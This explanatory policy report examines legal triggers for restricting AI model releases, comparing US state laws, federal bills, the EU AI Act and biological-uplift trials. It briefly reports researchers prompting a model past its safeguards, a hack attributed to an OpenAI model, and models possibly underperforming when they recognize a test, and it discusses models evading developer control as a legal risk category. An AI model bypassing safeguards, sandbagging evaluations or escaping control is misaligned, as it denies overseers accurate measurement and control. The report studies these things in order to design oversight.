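# Legal triggers for limiting the release of AI models: biological misuse, harm to minors, and how a standard threshold could be written

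## What it means to limit the release of an AI model

A limit on the release of an AI model is a rule, order or decision that keeps the model from some or all of its potential users. Developers impose such limits on themselves, and governments have begun to request or order them. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stagger the release of its model GPT-5.6 (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). That month it also barred foreign nationals from two models made by Anthropic, another large American developer, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Neither the request nor the ban rested on a statute written for AI models.

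Some newer laws and bills would formalize that power. They name a condition in advance, called the trigger, and require or authorize someone to limit a release once that condition is met. Triggers belong to a broader category that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, which are agreements or regulations that attach an action to a predefined condition. To judge whether a trigger is a good one, it helps to know first exactly what it would withhold and from whom.

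### The model and the product

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on data. Before people can use the model, someone has to load the weights onto suitable computers and build a product around them. The product is an app or online service with standing instructions to the model, filters that screen requests and answers, account checks, and perhaps a minimum age. Many products can run on one model, and often a company other than the developer builds them.

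Two releases by Anthropic on June 9, 2026 illustrate the difference. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 "share the same underlying model," according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like work on a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organizations for defensive security work. Both products have the underlying model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, but whether a member of the public can use that ability depends on the product.

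Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The release therefore carried two separate dangers, one in the model's weights, which made safeguards necessary, and one in a gap in the product's safeguards.

A product can also be dangerous when its underlying model has no alarming abilities. A model that writes warm, convincing dialogue is harmless in a tool for drafting business letters. But if an app with no age check instructs the same model to play a devoted partner and keep the conversation going, it may leave a lonely thirteen-year-old worse off. Testing the model's weights for weapons knowledge would not detect this risk.

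The distinction between a model and the product built on it determines whom a lawmaker should address. A rule about weights applies to the developer, while a rule about instructions, filters or age checks applies to whoever runs the app. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is completely separated from the product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that anyone running downloaded weights can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters.

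### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to an AI model: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmatic, downloadable and fully open. Four levels are enough for most legal purposes, though people often argue about release as a choice between open and closed.

The most restricted level of access to an AI model is internal use, where only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. This is not yet a release. The next level adds customers whom the developer or a government has approved. Google chose this level in September 2026 for Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, which it withheld from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A public hosted service is open to almost anyone with an account, but the weights stay on computers that the developer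 or its partners control. With open weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it.

A model can pass through several of these positions quickly. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider audience through a hosted service, and finally as open weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence. Z.ai co-authored the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai presented the model on August 14 while holding the weights back, and published them on August 28.

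The positions differ most in whether anyone can undo them. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, slow it down, cut off an abuser, repair a safeguard or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026) list these controls in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and observe that a download removes all of them for that copy. The June episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives 5:21 p.m. on June 12 as the time the order arrived, and the company cut off access to both models that day. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Withdrawing a hosted model stops further use, but it cannot take back what users have already learned or made.

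A developer cannot recall open weights after publishing them, because deleting its own download page does not remove the copies others have made. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, describes them as having "no undo button." A developer can always open a closed model later, as Tse and colleagues note, so it can correct the mistake of withholding weights for too long, although the delay harms the researchers and businesses who had to wait. A trigger for limiting a hosted service can therefore rely on evidence from actual use, but a trigger meant to prevent an open-weight release has to rely on evidence available beforehand.

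### The seven parts of a trigger

A legal trigger, for AI or anything else, has seven parts. The US limit on lead in children's products is a convenient example because it is simpler than anything in AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, cites it as a threshold set on a property of the product itself.

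| Part | The lead limit |
|---|---|
| Who is covered | Firms that make or import products for children of 12 and under |
| Which harm | Lead poisoning in children |
| What is measured | Total lead content in any accessible part |
| At what level | 100 parts per million |
| On what proof | A laboratory test |
| Who decides | The Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal regulator |
| What follows | Nobody may sell the product in the United States |

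The threshold is the number in the fourth row, and it does little without the other rows. If the manufacturer's word replaced the laboratory test, the limit would still be 100 parts per million, but fewer children would be safe. The rule is based on lead content rather than actual poisoning, so it can be enforced before a child gets sick. This works because the science connecting lead content to poisoning is old and good.

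Lead is also an easy case because a laboratory can measure it before the toy reaches a shop, chemists agree on how to do so, and a skeptic can buy the same toy and repeat the test. For AI, Bommasani and colleagues likewise consider when a quantity can be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it, but the answers are much less favorable. A developer can estimate the computation needed for training before it begins, but outsiders can confirm the figure only if they can monitor the computers. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities only once it exists. Effects on the public appear only after release, which is too late if the developer has released the weights openly.

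The scope rule, in the first row of the table, causes the most confusion. It decides which developers or models a law covers. "For children of 12 and under" is a scope rule, and a toy can fall within it without containing any lead. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Crossing that threshold brings extra duties but does not by itself prevent release. The trigger that limits a release is a further condition, about what the model can do or what has happened to people who used it.

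Part of the trouble is that writers use "threshold" both for rules that decide whom to examine and for triggers that limit a release. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny above that value, and they use it mainly to settle scope. They list four possible bases for a threshold, which are the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of the model, the model's own properties (such as test results), and its impact (such as the number of users). Any of these could also appear in a trigger, but a figure that makes a decent first filter may be a bad reason to keep a model off the market. Even if training computation predicts danger poorly, it may still be useful for deciding whom to examine.

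### What can follow

The last row of the lead table has one entry. For AI there is a ladder of possible consequences, here from mild to severe:

1. Disclosure. The developer publishes its test results and safety plans, or files them with a regulator, and the release goes ahead.
2. Added safeguards. The release goes ahead once the developer has put in further filters, monitoring or age checks, as when Fable 5 returned with its new classifier.
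3. Restriction to adults or to vetted users. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer," according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*.
4. Delay. Anthropic chose this for itself in November 2026, when it announced a six-week delay for its next frontier model and said that the wait could grow if its security work fell short, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported.
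5. A ban on open weights. The developer may host the model but may not publish it for download. Toh and Jain propose this treatment for the most capable systems.
6. A full block. Nobody outside the developer gets the model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers suspend release themselves when a model crosses certain "red lines," until a new evaluation clears it.
7. Withdrawal. People already have the model and lose it, as Anthropic's customers did on June 12.

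This ordering of restrictions by severity is approximate. A ban on open weights barely affects a company that only ever planned to host its model, but may put a company that depends entirely on downloads out of business. Withdrawal comes last because people have by then built work around the model, although withdrawing open weights has little effect because downloaded copies can't be recalled. Some restrictions also address only some harms. Limiting a model to adults, for example, does nothing about an adult who is planning an attack.

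The June order against Anthropic reached the top of this ladder with most of the seven parts missing. It had a decision-maker and a consequence, and it named a class of people who would lose access. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company received only verbal evidence. Nobody outside could tell what the government had measured or what level would have been too high. Anthropic objected that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be grounds for recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but it also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, so its stated objection was to the trigger rather than the power to block.

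### Two very different harms

People who call for a power to limit the release of AI models most often have biological misuse in mind, where someone who wants to start an outbreak uses a model to help obtain, produce or spread a pathogen. Few people want to do this and fewer could manage it, so the event is rare, but a single success could kill a great many people who had never used the model. The harm depends on a criminal third party, who has to get past the developer's safeguards or remove them, and then carry out the practical work. Since the aim is to act before any attack, the evidence has to come from tests and experiments, and it is often thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons, which is well short of showing that they would.

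Harm to the mental health of minors (users under 18) looks different from biological misuse in almost every respect. Much of the concern is about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The harm can happen without an attacker or a forbidden request. It falls on the user, through ordinary use and perhaps over months of conversation. Each case concerns one young person with their own history, so it is hard to establish how much the chatbot contributed, and there can be many cases if enough young people use it. Most of the evidence arrives after release, in complaints, lawsuits and studies. Much of the danger may also come from the app's instructions, its age checks and how it responds when a user mentions suicide, so the same model weights could be acceptable in another app or for an adult.

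One threshold may not work for both biological misuse and harm to minors. Recent American laws and bills on catastrophic risk mostly set the threshold at a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, and such a test can easily miss children who are harmed one at a time. If the number were lowered until a single child's breakdown counted, and the test applied to every general-purpose model, hardly any model could be released. A standard might instead keep the seven parts the same for both harms and fill them in differently, but it is unclear how much of the standard would then be shared.

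## The triggers written into current laws and bills

American laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, rely mainly on disclosure. The European Union's AI Act also lets regulators take a model off the market. Several proposals in the US Congress would give the federal government a similar power, but they differ widely on how much danger the government would have to show before using it.

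### How California moved from a ban to disclosure

Lawmakers first tried the stronger kind of rule, licensing the most advanced models, in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced in 2024. The bill called on the government to address "extreme risks" from advanced AI without barring new companies from the industry. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

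The same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a committee analysis for the state Assembly, the bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release, with outside auditors checking the work. It would also have created a new state agency to oversee developers and banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

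Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He agreed with its aim, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action." But he objected to the bill's scope rule, which selected models by the computation and money spent on training. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, while a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks. His other objection was about proof, because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. These objections leave open whether "unreasonable risk" would have worked as a trigger. The bill put no number on how much risk was unreasonable.

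California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the ban. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), they must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and protect whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law does not let any official block a model's release because the model is dangerous.

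SB 53 makes a developer's own commitments enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to withhold a model above some level of danger, releasing the model anyway violates the law. However, the developer writes that commitment and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer above the law's $500 million revenue threshold.

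New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or of causing at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

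Illinois' SB 315 belongs to the same group. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, which explains a federal bill discussed below, lists it with SB 53 and RAISE as "closely related" state statutes. The summary lists transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting as functions the federal bill would take over. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on this model of regulation, in which developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. That consensus exists partly because governors removed the bans from the bills that had them.

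### Where governments can already stop a release

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model." Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying with such a request.

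The Act attaches a surprisingly loose condition to this power. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern," but the clause on restriction and withdrawal does not repeat that requirement. Those measures are subject only to the general condition that a measure be necessary and appropriate, so the Act lets the Commission impose one of the most severe consequences without defining how dangerous a model must be.

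The US administration has limited releases with even less in writing. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, which two members of Congress discuss in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Participation is officially voluntary, but the staggered release of GPT-5.6 and the order against Anthropic came the same month, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

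American developers therefore face stricter treatment in practice than under any of the state laws, and they have less means of predicting it.

### What the federal bills would add

| Text | Whom it covers | What someone has to show | Who decides | What can follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (New York and Illinois have closely related laws) | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No danger; the duties always apply | The developer, under its own framework | Disclosure, and fines for violations | In force |
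| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | An imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through listed kinds of conduct | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Introduced, not passed |
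| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developers of advanced models | That the model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Block | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | That the model merits approval | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | That the model is unacceptably dangerous, under federal safety standards | Secretary of Commerce | Block | Discussion draft |
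| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of risky models | That the model is risky | Federal government | Shutdown or restriction | Proposed in July |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | A foreseeable, imminent risk at the same level as in the FRONTIER Act, from three listed sources | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Block on release or use | Circulated to lawmakers |

The FRONTIER Act describes in the most detail how a block would work. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The largest developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have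 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. According to Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then take the case to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

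Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary need not block a model entirely and may instead restrict it only for certain people, uses or channels of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. The Secretary may also restrict training a model and using it inside the company, neither of which is a release. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also applies to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, which have been trained further.

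The auditors and the Secretary would apply different tests. An auditor would judge whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and would have to refer a model that fails this test if the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue an emergency order after finding only the imminent risk. A model with large enough expected benefits could therefore pass its audit and still receive an emergency order.

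An emergency order can apply to anyone who has trained a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor. To learn of a danger from a smaller developer's model, the government would have to rely on the company's own reports, tips from the public or its own intelligence.

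The July bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been law in June, the government would have had to follow the procedure to act against Anthropic on those grounds. But the June order barred foreign nationals, and an administration might have argued that the order protected national security on some other ground.

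Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The biggest change concerns state law. The July text would have preempted (overridden) new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance. Hashim and colleagues report that by December, none of the three leading bills (FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI) would override stronger state laws.

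Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let them release one unless the government steps in. Both bills rely on independent organizations to do the evaluation. Schiff had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that all AI companies should be required to have truly independent monitors inside them.

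The SAFE AI Act would instead have the government's own evaluators test models before a company used them internally and again before it released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, so a model could be blocked without showing that disaster is near. The bill has a separate emergency power for models that pose what Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, calls "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the rest of the bill would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three and the delay its biggest problem.

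Other proposals are harder to compare because they define danger less specifically or address a different question. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the AI Kill Switch Act followed a July hack by an OpenAI model and would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state laws.

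The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's stated purpose is to give lawmakers data for later regulation. A company that refused the test would break the law whether or not its model was dangerous.

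None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when every unpassed bill lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the familiar threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk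 would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

The level in Anthropic's draft is almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, so most of the argument has been about who decides. The draft would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court for the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first and defend the order afterward. For a hosted model, waiting for the court might mean some extra weeks of exposure. But if a developer published a model's weights before the court ruled, the order would come too late.

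The court would also have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. His criticism is fair but somewhat overstated, because the court would have to find an imminent risk before it could block anything. However, the danger would count only as a condition to satisfy. A model that might kill 60 people and one that might kill six million would both satisfy it, and under the instructions that Hashim describes, the court would then focus on the harm that the order would do.

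Hashim also criticizes the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves, with no license or federal standards, and for stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Calvin thinks the limit on suspensions would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on failures to contain a model, but considers it much weaker overall.

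Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had promoted openly since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough," promised to revise it and suggested that future proposals would address some of the other issues. Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved after the unexplained order in June. The FRONTIER Act's requirements for written findings and a prompt hearing would also address that grievance, while still letting the government move quickly.

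### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The American texts take their definition of catastrophic risk largely from SB 53. In the July FRONTIER Act it is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model "will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to ..." or to over $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

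- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon "that is not publicly available."
- It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The two numbers would rarely decide a case about biological weapons, though they attract the most attention. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the dispute would be about whether the risk was real, not whether the toll would be 40 or 60, and the definition sets no minimum probability. "Foreseeable and material" excludes far-fetched and trivial risks, but two honest officials could look at the same tests and disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic is material.

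The phrase "materially contribute" broadens the definition because the model does not have to be the main cause of the harm. If an attacker had the equipment and motive but was stuck on one laboratory step, a model's help with that step could be a material contribution. The bill excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it.

SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, which concerns the quality of the help. The FRONTIER Act narrows the trigger further by excluding information that anyone can find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind the bill regulates). Suppose a model combines fragments from 30 published papers into one working set of instructions. The combined instructions are not public even though every fragment is, so the developer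 probably could not rely on this exclusion.

The text is less clear when a rival's model already gives the same help. The exclusion for public information does not count foundation models as a source, so a developer could not use it by pointing to a competitor's model. But the main clause covers only assistance "that is not publicly available" and does not say that foundation models don't count, so a developer could reasonably argue that help from a free public chatbot is publicly available. If a court accepted this argument, the first company to release a dangerous capability would weaken the case against every company that released it later.

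"Imminent" matters most for stopping a release, because the government can issue an emergency order only against an imminent catastrophic risk. In its ordinary sense, the word means that an attack is close, so the government would need evidence that someone was preparing one, which it will seldom have before a model is public. But the FRONTIER Act defines the term as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," which literally requires the risk to be present, not the catastrophe. On that reading, a model that could help with an attack tomorrow poses a present risk today, and the word adds almost nothing. A judge could choose either reading, and that choice would largely determine whether the government could act on test results alone.

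The phrase "a single incident" excludes harm that builds up from many small events. One release of a pathogen that kills 60 people is a single incident, but 60 poisonings by 60 unconnected users of the same model are not. The bill does not define "incident", so it is unclear whether an AI agent's attacks on 40 hospitals over a month would count as one. The developer's lawyers would presumably argue that they were 40 separate incidents.

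This phrase is also the main reason that the definition does not cover gradual psychological harm. A lawyer could argue that "injury" includes psychiatric harm, because the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk refers only to "serious injury," while its requirement to warn the police applies to an imminent risk of "serious *physical* injury." But if a chatbot contributed to 200 teenagers' breakdowns over a year, those would be 200 incidents with one victim each.

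The list of conduct is a second obstacle, because a chatbot that deepens a child's depression is not helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping control. American prosecutors have charged people with manslaughter for talking someone into suicide, but manslaughter is not on the bill's list of crimes. SB 53 has the same list and the same single-incident rule, and Anthropic's three sources of risk are no broader. The reach of the SAFE AI Act would depend partly on the safety standards the government wrote under it.

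The EU AI Act is the exception in requiring neither a minimum number of casualties nor a single incident. It defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health." The effects must be significant for the Union's market and able to spread at scale, and the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Widespread psychological harm to young users could arguably qualify, but a regulator would struggle to tie it to advanced capabilities if a much weaker model could cause the same harm.

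American drafters have mostly left harm to minors for other laws to address. The July FRONTIER Act preserves state laws that protect minors but preempts others, and Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft also exempts child-safety laws from preemption.

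## Biological uplift and what the trials have found

Under the federal bills, whether a model poses a catastrophic biological risk depends largely on whether it would "materially contribute" to an attack. Researchers measure that contribution as uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with a stated alternative. The results seem to conflict, since models outscore most virologists on written tests, but in the largest public laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those with only the internet.

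### What uplift measures

A claim about uplift means little unless it specifies who the person is, what they are trying to do, what they would otherwise have used, and how the researchers score the result. Changing one of these can shrink or eliminate a large uplift.

How much a model helps depends on the user's questions and on whether the user can spot a bad answer. People with some university training in biology may therefore gain more than complete novices, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. If researchers record only success or failure, a specialist who could have done the work anyway will show no uplift, even if the model saved a year.

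An attack has several stages, broadly planning, acquisition, production and delivery. Planning depends mostly on information, which a language model can supply, while the later stages depend more on practical skill and physical access. Most existing tests cover planning and some laboratory knowledge. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no agreed AI tests for the late stages, where the consequences could be greatest.

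The alternative, or baseline, is usually the internet without AI. OpenAI's safety framework instead uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Against that baseline, uplift keeps growing as models improve, even if each new model adds little. A regulator could also compare each new model with the one before it, but the comparison would then start again at every release, and a long series of small improvements might never cross a threshold.

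Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 show how measured uplift depends on the baseline. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift over published sources, which on the company's scale means that it saves an expert meaningful time. But the experts who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower, so its uplift over that model was about zero.

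Even "the internet" is a vague baseline. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems, with or without AI. The novices with AI did better on seven sets. On the eighth, the researchers gave everyone the key published paper, and the group without AI scored slightly higher, 0.58 against 0.53. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed most of AI's advantage, but they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is only suggestive.

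In the same study, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values consistent with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds, which compares right answers with wrong ones in each group. The percentage of right answers rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which most people would call three and a half times better, though the novices with AI still got about four in five answers wrong. The result would therefore meet a legal threshold of "four times more accurate" if it were calculated from odds, but not if it were calculated from percentages.

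Testers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. They often remove them to learn what the model could do for someone who got past them. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards, and about 90% of the participants who had AI gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

Early studies found little uplift. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans that people made with a language model and those made without one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an OpenAI evaluation of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone, also not statistically significant. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical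 interest.

By early 2025, models had overtaken experts on written tests. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and many of its questions include images. Scores are low because respondents must identify every correct statement in a list. Human experts average about 22%. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reports a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1.

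These scores measure a model's knowledge rather than what a novice can do with the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored about 28% on the virology test with AI and 5% without it. With AI, they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison probably favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The sample was also small, since only ten of the study's 57 participants took the written tests. Those ten switched between AI and no AI from one task to the next.

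The models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%.

Drafting a plan is closer to an attacker's work than answering test questions is. In one Anthropic trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists no such trial for any of the six other developers it compared, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

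Anthropic has also scored the laboratory protocols that people write with and without its models. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as its warning signal. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues caution that these were small trials without published confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. A model that recognizes a test may also underperform on it. If a law had blocked models that reached 2, the outcome for Opus 4.5 would have depended on a difference of 0.03, which the trial was probably too small to measure.

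Anthropic relied heavily on expert judgment to assess Mythos 5.1. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests the model can largely make up for a biologist's lack of specialist knowledge. But the exercise did not measure uplift in the strict sense, because no team worked without the model, and the biologists were all far from novices.

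### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

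Participants got safety training and a short course in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work or gave them protocols. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

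The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results lean toward a modest benefit:

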